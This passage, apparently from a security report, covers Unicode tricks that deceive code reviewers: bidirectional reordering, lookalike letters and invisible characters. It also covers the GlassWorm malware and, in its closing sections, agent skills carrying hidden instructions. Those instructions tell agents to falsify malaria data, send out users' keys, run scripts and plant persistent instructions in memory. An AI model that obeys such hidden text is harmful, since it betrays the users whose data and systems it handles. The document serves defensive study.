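Ownership was also the problem with the public record of the flaw. On October 18, MITRE issued two records against the Unicode specification, one for reordering and one for lookalike letters in function names. The reordering record in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2021-42574*, begins by describing an issue in the bidirectional algorithm in Unicode versions up to 14.0. Readers would usually take such a sentence to mean that version 15 contains the fix.

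The Unicode Consortium did not accept that its algorithm was at fault, and the record now includes a second description in the Consortium's words. According to this description, the issue lies "in the nature of international text" and affects applications that support any version of the standard. GCVE's *CVE-2021-42574* (2021), a copy of the record in another public database, is still labeled "Disputed".

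Davis, Leroy and colleagues made the Consortium's case at more length in January 2022. They wrote that Unicode had included and documented controls of this kind since its first version in 1991, and that several of its reports had warned about misleading order for years. But they admitted that the warnings had not worked. Only a few toolmakers had acted on them, and the makers of compilers and editors could hardly be expected to find the material and work out how it applied to them. The proposed working group would leave the algorithm unchanged and write better guidance for people who make programming tools.

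The Consortium has the better case on the technical question. The algorithm has to put right-to-left text in a readable order, and so would any replacement. Boucher and Anderson make nearly the same point when they predict that a successor to Unicode would very likely provide the same functions and allow the same attack.

### Compiler or editor

Boucher and Anderson want compilers to provide the main defense. Their simplest proposal is to ban direction controls from source code. A programmer who needs one in a string would write an escape sequence, a visible code that stands for the character. They prefer a narrower ban on unterminated controls, so that people can still write ordinary Hebrew or Arabic comments. They want the check to be on unless someone deliberately turns it off. On their Trojan Source website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, they ask for compilers to give an error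 or a warning for unterminated controls, and for language specifications to formally forbid them.

Compiler checks for direction controls have precedents. Most C compilers already warn by default when a program uses `gets`, an unsafe function for reading input. Nearly all the compilers tested also refused function names that contained invisible characters. A fix in the compiler protects everyone who builds the program, whatever editor they use.

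The Java team replied that this was an issue for code editors, not the language. The developers of LLVM, a widely used family of compilers, put their checks in a separate code-checking tool because checks in the compiler would have slowed it down.

Cox went further in a post published on the day of the disclosure. He denied that the attack was new and linked to earlier examples in Go, Rust, C++ and Ruby from 2017 to 2020. The paper also mentions the Go report and notes that it led to no patch. Cox mainly argued for putting the fix in code review tools and editors, because most projects use one review tool and a few common editors, while many more programs act on text files containing comments or strings. Build scripts, package lists and configuration files have the same weakness as source code, and each type has its own parser. Rust's compiler began rejecting the controls that same day, but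 as far as Cox could tell, the file that lists a Rust project's dependencies still allowed them.

He also doubted that attackers need the trick, because maintainers who accept changes from strangers often do not read them closely. His example is event-stream, a JavaScript package that an attacker took over by gaining its maintainer's trust. The attacker put the malicious code only in the package's compressed version, which people rarely read, and the developers of the targeted application missed it.

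Cox is right about the number of programs, and his argument has become stronger since, because a coding agent's instruction file never passes through a compiler. But his remedy depends on people reading code in the repaired tools, and they also read it in emails, chat messages and error messages. A compiler check catches the change wherever people read the code. His point about careless reviewers is a weaker reply to Boucher and Anderson, because a trick that defeats careful reviewers matters most to the projects that have them.

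In the Unicode standard that came out of the working group, Leroy and Davis side mostly with the editors. They say that tools should not prohibit direction controls, because people need them to display mixed text correctly. Davis, Leroy and colleagues had given the example of a Hebrew comment that mentions two English abbreviations. Without a control, its phrases appear in the wrong order and the comment makes no sense. Leroy and Davis add that much source code is generated by other programs and never seen by a human, so a compiler should not need complicated rules about appearance to process it.

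They also show that a ban would miss part of the problem. In one example, a line of Ada appears to loop over the Hebrew alphabet from the first letter to the last. The two letters are swapped in the stored line, so the range is empty and the loop never runs. The line contains two Hebrew letters but no direction controls. In another example, a C++ program seems to print "encountered 0 errors" when there are none and to leave out the number otherwise. It does the reverse, because a string that looks empty contains a right-to-left mark. A mark has no closing character, so a rule about unterminated controls does not apply to it.

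The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Leroy and Davis think it may be useful for tools to warn when a control's effect extends from a comment or string into the code beside it, and the rule against unterminated controls is meant to catch those cases. They still differ on whether the tool should warn or refuse, and on whether the display also needs repair, which the Ada loop shows it does.

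### Displaying code by its structure

The repair that Leroy and Davis propose is called basic ordering. The bidirectional annex permits software to apply its algorithm to separate segments of a structured text instead of to the whole line. Basic ordering uses this permission for source code. It can be followed on a line of Rust adapted from the standard, in which `AB` stands for a variable with a two-letter Hebrew name:

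Stored: `if x + AB == 1 {`

Shown as plain text: `if x + 1 == BA {`

The program compares the sum of x and the Hebrew variable with 1, but the reader sees a comparison of x + 1 with the Hebrew variable. The equals signs and the digit have no strong direction, so the display places them in the same right-to-left run as the Hebrew letters. Again, the line contains no direction control, and someone could have written it without meaning any harm.

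Basic ordering begins by splitting the line into atoms, pieces that the display must never break up or mix. Each word or symbol of the language is an atom, and so is each run of spaces between them. The example has 13:

`if` · space · `x` · space · `+` · space · `AB` · space · `==` · space · `1` · space · `{`

A comment or string consists of several atoms because its opening and closing delimiters are separate from its contents. A number is always a single atom, even if it contains a decimal point.

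The second step lays out the atoms in one direction throughout the document, normally left to right. Editors may also let the user choose right to left, but the file's contents never determine the direction. In the example, the `==` now has to appear after the Hebrew name and before the 1.

Only then does the editor apply the bidirectional algorithm, and it applies it inside each atom separately. Twelve of the 13 atoms look the same as before. The Hebrew name appears from right to left, as its readers expect:

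Shown with basic ordering: `if x + BA == 1 {`

Numbers always run left to right. The text of a comment takes its direction from the first letter that has one, so a comment that starts with a Hebrew letter runs right to left even when the surrounding code is displayed left to right.

The three Trojan Source effects depend on a control inside a comment or string moving something outside it. With basic ordering, a control's effect stops at the edge of its atom. The reader of the bank program would see the comment end and "return" after it as code. The rights check would appear inside the comment that disables it, and the stretched string would show its full length.

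Leroy and Davis reject the simpler approach of switching the algorithm off and showing every character from left to right, because it makes Hebrew and Arabic illegible or, worse, misleading. They give an Arabic string that would then look like a badly drawn "welcome", although the program prints "forbidden father".

In 2022 Davis, Leroy and colleagues suggested showing each direction control as a small visible label and ordering the text as if the control had no effect. They later changed their minds about the ordering. The 2024 standard also recommends that editors offer visible labels, but it requires the controls to keep their effect. Otherwise an Arabic string that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google" can appear to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. An editor that disables a control can therefore create a false display, just as stripping control sequences from a file name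 can.

For a website, the extra work is small. Sites with syntax highlighting already wrap each piece of code in its own HTML element, and basic ordering only requires them to set a direction on each one. Recognizing the programming language is harder, and the software may also have to recognize a second language inside a string. Leroy and Davis show a search pattern for the Hebrew form of "Google, Inc." that seems to match the nonsensical "Inc. ,Google" if the editor treats it as plain text. The same difficulty applies to commands that coding agents propose, which often contain a short program in quotation marks.

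### Conversion to plain text

Basic ordering does not help a reader whose software shows code as plain text, such as a terminal displaying a diff or an email program displaying a patch. For those cases, Leroy and Davis describe a procedure that adds direction controls to the file in places where the language ignores them, so that the ordinary algorithm produces the right order.

The procedure goes through each line atom by atom. It first removes any marks in the spaces between words and symbols. In one line of Rust in the standard, two such marks make a left shift, which moves a number's bits to the left, look like a right shift. Removing the marks makes the line display correctly. Whenever an atom could end in right-to-left text, the procedure then adds a left-to-right mark at the next place where doing so does not change what the program means. In the line with the Hebrew variable, it puts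 one invisible mark after the name, which keeps the `==` and the 1 in the right place, even in an email.

If a comment might start with right-to-left text, the procedure puts an isolate around its contents, and it closes any control the author left open. It cannot do the same in a string, because an added character would change what the program stores or prints. If a string contains an unterminated control and more text follows on the line, the procedure reports an error and leaves the decision to a person. Boucher and Anderson's rule would reject the same string.

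A project can require every contribution to go through this conversion so that its code looks right in almost any tool. Running the conversion twice gives the same result as running it once, so an automatic check can convert a file and see whether it changed. Exceptions include strings that contain patterns or markup and some strings with unpaired brackets.

The procedure also works only in languages that permit the marks. Ada has allowed them wherever a space is allowed since 2012, and Rust allows left-to-right and right-to-left marks in the same places. The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UAX #9, Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm* (2023) added to the annex itself a note on converting program text, and the 2026 edition recommends that languages allow such characters.

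The method protects reviewers from invisible characters by inserting more of them, so a project that forbids every direction control would have to reject its own converted files. Such a project can avoid the conflict by writing its code entirely in English, as many do, but not every project has that option.

### The fixes in released tools

The changes that followed the disclosure are spread over all the places the two camps had argued about. Boucher and Anderson listed most of them in 2023, and Leroy and Davis reported the use of basic ordering in 2024:

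| Tool | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Warning banner, with the controls shown as code points |
| Bitbucket | Controls shown as code points |
| GitLab | Controls and possible lookalikes made visible |
| Visual Studio Code | Controls and possible lookalikes visible by default; basic ordering since version 1.66 |
| Visual Studio | Basic ordering, which it already had in some form before 2022 |
| Emacs | Highlighting where the use of a control looks suspicious |
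| Rust compiler | Error for controls not written as escape sequences |
| GCC, a compiler for C and C++ | Warning, on by default |
| LLVM, also for C and C++ | Checks in a separate tool, clang-tidy |
| Java | No change to the language |

Both Microsoft editors depart from the standard by displaying all comments from left to right. Corbet (2021), in *Exposing Trojan Source exploits in Emacs*, reported that the Emacs developers disagreed about how an editor should flag such text. He also observed that the flaw had by then produced much more publicity than actual attacks.

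None of the language specifications had changed by 2023. GCC and Rust give a warning or an error by default, but Java programmers depend on their editor and review site. About half of the compiler maintainers Boucher and Anderson contacted were working on a patch or had promised one.

Nobody lists approval dialogs among the tools that should defend against Trojan Source, although *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on securing coding agents, names it as a threat to them because a person may approve a command that differs from the one displayed. Boucher and Anderson's tests included Bash, and a command that an agent proposes usually goes straight from the dialog to a shell, with no compiler in between to issue a warning. The dialog itself therefore has to display the command in its true order.

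## Lookalike letters in names and addresses

Basic ordering puts each word and symbol of a program in its proper place on the screen, but it does not change the letters inside a name. Many alphabets share letter shapes, and characters that look the same but have different code points are called lookalikes, homoglyphs or confusables. Because compilers compare names by their code points, two names that a reader cannot tell apart can refer to different variables, functions or packages.

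### A loop that clears only the diagonal

Leroy and Davis give the example of a C function that appears to set every number in a matrix to zero. It has two counters. Both look like i on the screen, but the inner one is a Cyrillic letter. Here a capital `I` stands for the Cyrillic letter:

```
for (int i = 0; i < rows; ++i) {
  double* row = matrix[i];
  for (int I = 0; I < columns; ++I) {
    row[i] = 0.0;
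  }
}
```

The reader sees two counters with the same name, which C allows. Inside the inner loop, that name would refer to the inner counter, so `row[i]` would move along the row. In the stored program, the `i` in `row[i]` is the Latin letter, which names the outer counter and so gives the row number. The function writes repeatedly to cell 0 of row 0, then to cell 1 of row 1, and so on. In a three-by-three matrix, it makes nine assignments but clears only the three cells on the diagonal.

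Displaying the line better would not help, because every character on it already appears in the right place and color. Leroy and Davis describe the problem as global because the two names may be far apart in a file or in different files.

### Results in 12 languages

Boucher and Anderson tried the same idea with function names. Their programs defined two functions that both appeared to be named `sayHello`, one with a Latin H and the other with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. A program that seemed to call `sayHello` printed "Goodbye, World!". The attack worked in 10 of the 12 languages in which they had tried reordering, all except assembly and Solidity. MITRE tracks it separately from reordering, as CVE-2021-42694.

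Apple's clang compiled the program in C and C++, but the tested versions of GCC stopped with a stray-token error. The wording of that error suggests that GCC rejected any such letter in a name rather than detecting a resemblance. Rust's compiler built the program but warned that the name contained a confusable letter from another script and should be checked. Boucher and Anderson considered this warning a well-designed defense and a precedent for compiler checks on direction controls.

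### What normalization merges

Normalization converts the two spellings of "café" into one, and it has several forms. Leroy and Davis recommend NFC for programming languages that distinguish capitals from small letters. NFC replaces a letter and a separate accent with the single accented letter, if Unicode has one. They recommend NFKC for languages that ignore case. NFKC does the same but also turns stylistic variants, such as bold mathematical letters, into plain ones.

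Neither form merges the Latin A with the Greek and Cyrillic letters that look like it, because Unicode treats them as different letters. The Cyrillic letter in the false `sayHello` stands for the sound n, and its lowercase version does not look like an h. Software that merged it with the Latin H would corrupt Russian text.

Adding normalization to an existing language can also change what programs do. Leroy and Davis show a C++ program with two counters named `lignes_imprimées` ("lines printed"), one for the total and one for a single document, which differ only in how the é is encoded. The program works until normalization merges the two names, after which it reports a total of zero and doubles the count for each document. Leroy and Davis advise language designers to warn about such pairs before adding normalization.

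NFKC can cause the reverse problem, in which names that look different are the same. In an example Python function, a bold italic r appears to hold a vector and a plain r appears to hold its length. Python treats them as one variable, so the function returns a single number when the reader expects a vector.

### Comparing skeletons

Hadley and Pournader (2026), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, the Unicode Consortium's Technical Standard #39, define a test for resemblance. It reduces each name to a "skeleton" and treats two names as confusable if their skeletons are identical. The computation has five steps:

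1. Put the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen, and mirror any brackets that the display would mirror.
2. Split accented letters into a letter and an accent.
3. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
4. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, a character or short sequence that represents its shape.
5. Split accented letters again, in case the prototypes contain any.

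The prototypes come from a data file that the Consortium publishes. The prototype of œ is the sequence oe, and that of the digit 1 is a small l. The standard's own example of a confusable pair is "paypal" and a version with two Cyrillic letters, which appear here as capitals:

| Stage | Genuine name | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | `paypal` | `pAypAl` |
| After steps 1 to 3 | `paypal` | `pAypAl` |
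| After steps 4 and 5 | `paypal` | `paypal` |

The data also list capital I and small l as confusable, so the method can detect the PayPaI address of 2000, which used only Latin letters.

The test is deliberately coarse. If one name matches a second and the second matches a third, the first must match the third, even if those two are not very alike. Hadley and Pournader acknowledge that it can flag too much. A score of how similar two characters look would be more precise, but it would need better data and much more computation. Many programming fonts make I and l look clearly different, and Leroy and Davis suggest that an editor that can detect which font is in use could leave such pairs out.

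The data are also less thorough for rare characters, so Leroy and Davis recommend a separate warning for characters outside a list of those in common use. This warning would catch, for example, a letter that represents a click sound and looks exactly like an exclamation mark.

Skeletons can also be used to detect fake comment endings. In one of the standard's Java examples, a comment seems to end just before a check for a missing value. The asterisk in the apparent ending is a lookalike, so the check is still part of the comment and never runs. Leroy and Davis recommend a warning whenever the skeleton of a comment's text contains the skeleton of its closing mark. They do not recommend this for strings, which often contain curly quotation marks legitimately.

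### Which names to compare

A skeleton is useful only if there is another name to compare it with. Leroy and Davis illustrate this with a two-file C project. One file defines two functions whose names are entirely Cyrillic but look like `isspace` and `exp` from C's standard library. The other file calls the real `isspace` and has two variables that both look like `c`.

| Names the tool compares | What it finds | What it misses |
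|---|---|---|
| Those in the same file | The two variables | Both false functions |
| Those in the whole project | The two variables and the false `isspace` | The false `exp`, because the project never uses the real one |
| Those visible to the compiler at each point, including library names | The two variables and both false functions | Nothing in this example |

The last option is the hardest to build, but it also avoids warnings about unrelated local variables. Rust compares names across a whole crate, the unit of code that its compiler builds together. Leroy and Davis expect this to miss little in practice, since a project that uses a library function will normally contain that function's name.

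Rust does not report lookalike names when both consist of ASCII characters (the basic English letters, digits and signs), according to *non_ascii_idents.rs*, the compiler file that contains these checks. It therefore does not catch the confusion of l with 1 that seven entries in Wheeler's voting contest relied on. The feature's design proposal, *non_ascii_idents*, put lookalikes within one script out of scope and compared them to l and I, which look alike in some fonts.

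### Mixed scripts within a name

A name that mixes alphabets can be suspicious even if no other name resembles it. But a rule against mixing would reject many ordinary names. A Russian programmer may well call a class `HTTPЗапрос` ("HTTPRequest").

Leroy and Davis solve this by splitting names into chunks where a reader sees a new word begin. They split before a capital letter that comes directly before or after a small letter, and on either side of an underscore. `HTTPЗапрос` becomes `HTTP` and `Запрос`, and each chunk has only one script.

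The tool then flags a chunk if both of these conditions hold:

- It mixes scripts in a way that is not standard for Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, where Latin letters are common.
- A lookalike of the whole chunk exists that uses only one of the scripts in it, and only characters in common use.

The tool splits the false `sayHello` into `say` and `Hello`. It flags the second chunk because it has one Cyrillic letter and four Latin ones and looks the same as the all-Latin "Hello". The name `Δt`, common in physics, passes. Its Greek delta does not look like a Latin letter, and its t does not look like a Greek one, so the reader can see that the name mixes scripts.

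The chunk test cannot find a name that is wholly in the wrong script. The Cyrillic counter in the matrix function passes because a one-letter name cannot mix scripts. The skeleton and chunk tests therefore complement each other:

| Case | Skeleton comparison | Chunk test |
|---|---|---|
| The Cyrillic counter in the matrix function | Finds it | Misses it |
| `sayHello` with a Cyrillic H | Finds it if the Latin name is also present | Finds it |
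| "scope" entirely in Cyrillic letters | Finds it if the Latin name is also present | Misses it |
| Capital I in place of small l | Finds it if both names are present, but Rust skips the pair | Misses it |
| A lookalike in a web address inside a string | Misses it, because it compares only names | Misses it |

Rust's mixed-script warning instead checks all the names in a crate together and appears if the only letters used from a script are ones that look like letters from another script. One clearly Cyrillic letter in any name makes the compiler treat Cyrillic as intentional, so a project with genuine Russian names loses this warning and depends on the skeleton comparison.

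### Programmers who write in several scripts

People who switch between alphabets also create lookalikes by accident. Leroy and Davis describe a programmer who wants to name a class `HTTPОтвет` ("HTTPResponse"). With the keyboard still set to Latin letters, the programmer types `HTTPOtwe`, notices the mistake, deletes the last three letters and switches keyboards. The Latin O looks right, so it stays. Later uses of the name with a Cyrillic О fail to compile, and rereading the code does not reveal why because the two letters look the same.

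The quality of the check matters most to these programmers. Some tools mark every letter that resembles an ASCII character. The Rust proposal lists 20 lowercase Cyrillic letters with Latin lookalikes, including the very common а, е and о, so such a tool would mark most words in a Russian program. Leroy and Davis expect users to turn the tool off, an example of warning fatigue.

Banning a script flags every name written in it, even those no one could confuse with another. A warning about colliding names flags nothing in a program with Russian names unless two of them look the same, and then it flags both. Unlike the warning, however, a ban also catches a lookalike that appears only once.

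Rust offers both approaches. By default, it warns about colliding names, suspicious scripts and uncommon characters, and an optional setting forbids all non-ASCII names. Clippy, Rust's additional code checker, can restrict names to a chosen set of scripts, as described in Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.DISALLOWED_SCRIPT_IDENTS*. The Rust proposal allowed non-ASCII names by default so that beginners who do not write in English would not have to find a setting they had never heard of. It made the check for colliding names a warning rather than an error because the list of lookalikes will grow, and additions could otherwise stop old programs from compiling.

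The proposal also argued that the ASCII-only setting is enough for projects in English, and that other projects probably belong to students, small groups or regional companies, which are less attractive targets. The setting is enough for English projects, except against lookalikes within ASCII. The claim about other projects is a guess, and a regional company such as a bank may well be an attractive target.

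For accidental errors, Leroy and Davis want the check to run in the editor or during compilation, because a check that runs only after a successful build cannot explain why a build failed. A reviewer looking for deliberate deception can still use a check that runs after the build.

### Editors and review sites

Boucher and Anderson tested how editors and code-hosting sites display lookalikes. On macOS and Ubuntu, all of them displayed the false name convincingly. On Windows, nearly all did, but Eclipse had no glyph for the letter and Vim drew it wrongly. The fixes that followed in GitLab and Visual Studio Code also covered lookalikes, but those in GitHub and Bitbucket did not.

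In 2025 James Fuller, a contributor to the widely used data-transfer program curl, proposed a large cleanup of some scripts. In it, he replaced one letter in a web address with a lookalike. According to curl's *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025), no reviewer or automatic check noticed. One trial with one team does not show how often reviewers miss such changes, and the size of the cleanup may have helped hide the letter.

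GitHub's diff marks a replaced letter as changed, but the old and new versions look the same, so the reviewer cannot tell what changed. Gitea, another code-hosting program, marks the new character as unusual. GitHub had introduced a warning about hidden characters two weeks before curl published its account, but the warning did not cover lookalikes because they are visible. On the day of publication, GitHub told curl that it was treating the problem as a security issue and working on a fix.

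curl did not wait. It added an automatic check that rejects non-ASCII characters except for a short list of permitted ones and some specific files. This was practical because most of curl's files were already plain ASCII, though the developers still had to rewrite characters in their test files as visible escape sequences. The check covers strings, comments and scripts, where Rust's name checks do not apply.

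Projects that cannot ban other scripts could use skeletons here too. A diff already contains the old and new versions of a line. If their skeletons match but their code points differ, the review site can flag the line, whatever language the file uses.

### Domain and package names

Addresses are especially difficult because a lookalike can be a legitimate name in its own language. Hadley and Pournader give the example of "circle", which has a lookalike made only of Cyrillic letters. The Latin version fits under .com and the Cyrillic one under .рф, Russia's Cyrillic domain. A browser might warn when the name and the ending are in different scripts, but many legitimate addresses also mix scripts this way.

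The domain name system stores names containing non-ASCII characters in Punycode, an encoding that uses only ASCII. Boucher and Anderson point out that the encoding does not itself prevent lookalike attacks. It can expose one if the software displays the encoded name. Gijs (2019), in a discussion of the web's URL standard, noted that Chrome did this for some lookalike addresses. Someone reviewing a script or an agent's download command usually sees the address as the author wrote it, without a browser's checks.

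Package names carry a similar risk, since one line in a dependency list can bring in thousands of lines of code. On October 16, 2025, someone uploaded a fake version of Nethereum, a library for the Ethereum blockchain, to NuGet, the main package collection for Microsoft's .NET. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a Cyrillic letter replaced the last e in "Nethereum" and that the package stole cryptocurrency wallet keys. NuGet removed it four days later.

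ReversingLabs (2025), a security company, linked the package to a campaign of 14 packages that began in July. The attackers inflated the download counts, so the counts do not show how many developers the name fooled. Only this package on the company's list has a lookalike letter in its name. The others have plausible names in ordinary letters, such as NethereumNet and Coinbase.Net.Api. ReversingLabs also found an earlier false package on NuGet that used four Armenian and Cyrillic letters in its name.

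Another NuGet package, with no lookalike letters in its name, lasted far longer. In *Malicious NuGet Package Typosquats Popular .NET Tracing Library to Steal Wallet Passwords*, Boychenko (2025) found that Tracer.Fody.NLog had been available for more than five years and had about 2,000 downloads. Its publisher was "csnemess", one letter longer than the real maintainer's "csnemes". The Cyrillic lookalikes were inside the compiled library, where they could mislead an analyst or defeat a simple text search. Someone reading a dependency list would have seen the package's true name. Google's AI Overview described the package as a useful adapter.

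A diff that adds a new dependency has no old name for comparison, so a review tool would need a list of existing packages, which the registry already has. The Unicode Consortium describes a rule for domain registries under which the first name registered blocks any later name that differs only by designated lookalikes. Both scripts remain available under this rule. Rust's package collection is stricter and kept its existing restrictions on package names when the language began to accept non-ASCII names in code. Either policy would have stopped the false Nethereum but not NethereumNet.

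## Characters that leave no mark on the screen

A reader with a good font may notice that a lookalike letter is slightly the wrong shape. Other characters have no shape or width, so even a careful reviewer cannot see them on an ordinary display.

Unicode classes most of these characters as "default ignorable", which means that software that does not support one should show nothing instead of the empty box that usually stands for a missing glyph. Showing nothing is therefore correct, and it is what readers want in prose.

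### What the characters are for

| Family | Ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner | Makes neighboring characters combine, as in some Sinhala letters, or in the emoji that merges a woman and a laptop |
| Zero-width non-joiner | Keeps neighboring letters from connecting, as in many Persian words |
| Zero-width space | Marks where a line may break in scripts that put no spaces between words, such as Khmer |
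| Variation selectors | Choose a form of the character before them, such as a colored heart instead of a black one |
| Tag characters | Spell out the region in three flag emojis |
| Unusual line endings | Start a new line in text from systems with other conventions |

All of these characters can appear in source code for good reasons. Leroy and Davis show a procedure whose Persian name, meaning "update", needs a non-joiner, and a variable for Sri Lanka whose Sinhala spelling needs a joiner. In one of their mathematical operators, a variation selector slants the equals sign, though the same selector has no effect after a plus sign.

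Tag characters have the narrowest use. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text but has since largely abandoned that purpose. The set includes an invisible counterpart of every printable ASCII character, as Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026) explains, so a string of them can spell any English sentence. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales still use them. The Welsh flag is stored as a black flag, the invisible letters gbwls and an end marker, seven code points that appear as one picture.

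### Line endings that only the editor obeys

Unusual line endings can be invisible in one program and have an obvious effect in another. The C program in the first section uses one of them, Unicode's line separator. The editor starts a new line at that character but the compiler does not, so the check that looks like code is really part of a comment.

According to Leroy and Davis, a language can safely either accept every line ending on Unicode's list or treat the ones it doesn't recognize as errors. If it treats them as errors, it must do so inside comments too, because that is where the check disappeared.

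Editors should start a new line at every such character, whatever the language. They may add a warning, but they should never remove or ignore the character. The line break alone does not expose the trick, because a line of its own makes the false check look convincing. The editor also has to color the text as a comment up to the next line ending that the language recognizes. The reader of the C program would then see the check on a separate line, but in the color of a comment.

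An editor can also offer to convert all line endings to one kind. In this program, the conversion would change what runs, because the check would become active code instead of a comment. A reviewer should therefore treat the converted file as a new version.

### GlassWorm

In October 2025, Koi Security reported finding a worm in extensions for the Visual Studio Code editor. Koi named it GlassWorm because invisible characters made its malicious code disappear from code editors. According to SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With ‘GlassWorm’ Malware*, the characters were variation selectors. The worm stole passwords and keys for GitHub and for npm, the main JavaScript package collection, and used them to infect more packages and extensions. It also targeted 49 cryptocurrency extensions and gave the attackers remote access to the machine.

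Anyone who opened an infected file saw blank space where the hidden code was. JavaScript does not run variation selectors, so some visible code had to turn them back into a program first. A reviewer could have found that decoder even though the characters it decoded were invisible. Few users had a chance to check the code first, because Visual Studio Code updates extensions automatically by default.

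Koi detected the worm by its behavior. On October 17, the company's risk-scoring system flagged version 1.8.3 of the CodeJoy extension. Fluid Attacks, another security company, reports that this apparently ordinary productivity tool was making suspicious network connections and trying to access credentials without permission. Checking behavior works even if nobody can read the code, but only after the code has started to run.

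Early counts of the infected extensions and their downloads differ. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reported seven extensions on Open VSX, an open-source alternative to Microsoft's marketplace, with more than 10,700 downloads. A few days later, Red Hot Cyber's *Visual Studio Code under attack* (2025) reported at least eleven on Open VSX, one in Microsoft's marketplace and about 35,800 installations. Growth may not explain the difference, because Fluid Attacks attributes about 36,000 downloads to the first seven extensions alone. None of these figures is a count of victims, since one developer can install several extensions.

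Techzine reported that Open VSX began scanning extensions at publication. The worm still returned, and on November 10, ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025) listed three more Open VSX extensions, with over 10,000 combined downloads, that again carried its code in invisible characters.

In March 2026 the campaign reached source repositories. Aikido Security found at least 151 GitHub repositories that the attackers had compromised between March 3 and 9, according to Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code*. The attackers seem to have used language models to write convincing ordinary changes to go with the hidden code, which a maintainer looking through the history would have seen only as empty space.

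The same wave included a package for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI agents to tools. Koi Security's *GlassWorm hits MCP* calls it the campaign's first confirmed move into the MCP ecosystem. An infected MCP package reaches an agent more directly than an infected editor extension does, because the agent calls the package as part of its work.

Some attacks grouped under the GlassWorm name do not depend on invisible characters. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm invades GitHub, npm, Open VSX and VS Code* ties the repositories Aikido reported to two other reports from March 13 and 14, one on 72 malicious extensions and one on hundreds of Python repositories. In the Python cases, the attackers took over accounts and overwrote the projects' commit history. A better display of proposed changes helps little against this method because the attackers can change the code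 without proposing anything for review.

### When the reader is a language model

GlassWorm needed a decoder because a JavaScript engine cannot run invisible text as code, but a language model may not need one. Several models have followed instructions written entirely in tag characters, so an agent can act on text that a person cannot see.

A compiler discards comments, but an agent that loads a file as text receives them with the rest of the file, and nothing in the syntax stops the agent from acting on them. How an agent responds to hidden text depends on its training, safeguards and permissions, so the same file may be harmless with one agent and dangerous with another.

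Skills show the problem most clearly. A skill is a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, such as analyzing data or administering a server, and anyone can publish one. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats to the skill ecosystem, dates the first documented campaign to spread malware through skills to February 2026. The campaign involved more than 30 skills aimed at users of OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some of these skills were still available when the study appeared in May.

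### Hidden instructions in agent skills

The usual advice is to read a skill's main document, SKILL.md, and its scripts before installing it. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) gives some idea of how often that advice fails. VirusTotal, which scans files for malware, analyzed 35,878 user-submitted skills and classed 6,637 as malicious. Of these, 62 percent contained no malicious code, and the harmful part was a plain-language instruction in the documentation.

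In 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4 percent, the author had hidden the instruction:

| Technique | Skills | What the reviewer sees | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long run of blank lines | 56 | A document that seems to end early | Going to the very end of the file |
| HTML comment | 28 | Nothing, on a page that shows the formatted document | The raw text |
| Invisible characters | 6 | An empty line or ordinary text | A tool that reveals or counts hidden characters |

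The runs of blank lines were between 78 and 825 lines long. One skill looked up health statistics from the World Health Organization. Its last line, after 733 blank lines, was an instruction to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero regardless of the data. Another skill wrote sales emails. After 672 blank lines, it had an instruction to send a blind copy of each email, with the user's research spreadsheet, to an outside address. A scanner that cuts off long files could miss such a line for the same reason a person could.

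HTML comments do not appear on GitHub, on marketplace pages or in editors' formatted previews. Four skills that offered to help configure connections to other services used hidden comments to make the agent send the user's access keys to an outside server without mentioning it. Another skill, a checklist for reviewing code security, had a hidden comment with an instruction to download and run a script. Fourteen more of the 28 skills had usable documentation followed by a comment that registered the agent with an external hub.

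The six skills with invisible characters had only four distinct payloads, and some were demonstrations. In one, the reviewer saw four lines about making a million dollars. A line that looked empty held 182 tag characters encoding an instruction for the agent to run a placeholder command. Another made the agent open the calculator, a traditional, harmless way to show that an attack works.

A third skill was presented as a tool for finding hidden Unicode in an agent's memory files. Its title, introduction and headings contained 888 zero-width characters. They encoded an instruction to add an advertisement to every later reply and to store that instruction in the agent's permanent memory, where it could remain after the skill was removed. The same file ended with a visible note telling automated scanners that the file was safe.

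These numbers are lower bounds, because VirusTotal counted a skill only if its system had already flagged the hidden instruction itself as malicious. A skill that also hid its instruction from the scanner would not be among the 90. The sample includes only skills that somebody chose to submit, and the study did not test how many agents would have obeyed. Still, the ratio of 90 to 6,637 is lopsided enough to support the study's main point that most malicious skills conceal nothing and rely on readers who skim or don't read.

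VirusTotal's first recommendation is to review the raw file and look at its end. That deals with 84 of the 90, but not with invisible characters, because a renderer still displays the "raw" file on the reviewer's screen and leaves the same characters blank.

### Phishing that deceived the filters

Security researchers call the use of tag characters to hide text "ASCII smuggling". Microsoft was searching email for it, as a sign of instructions meant for AI assistants, when it found something else. The search matched roughly 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The volume peaked at 2.37 million a day on February 26, nearly vanished every weekend, and dropped sharply after May 15.

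The sampled messages were phishing emails that offered business loans and contained no hidden instructions. The sender had put a single invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding". The recipient still saw "funding", but a filter that searched for those seven letters in a row would not find them. A filter based on a language model could also fail to recognize the word, because the extra character can split it into unfamiliar tokens.

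These emails showed the person the intended word and were meant to make the machine misread it, whereas the skills hid text from the person that the machine could read. The fourth of VirusTotal's invisible payloads worked like the emails. In a skill for cleaning up text, a visible sentence told the agent to send the user's configuration files and keys to an outside address, and 79 zero-width spaces kept simple keyword rules from matching it.

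Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) had already described the same trick, in which invisible characters broke up keywords in phishing emails. The new elements were the scale and the use of tag characters, which AI security research had made famous.

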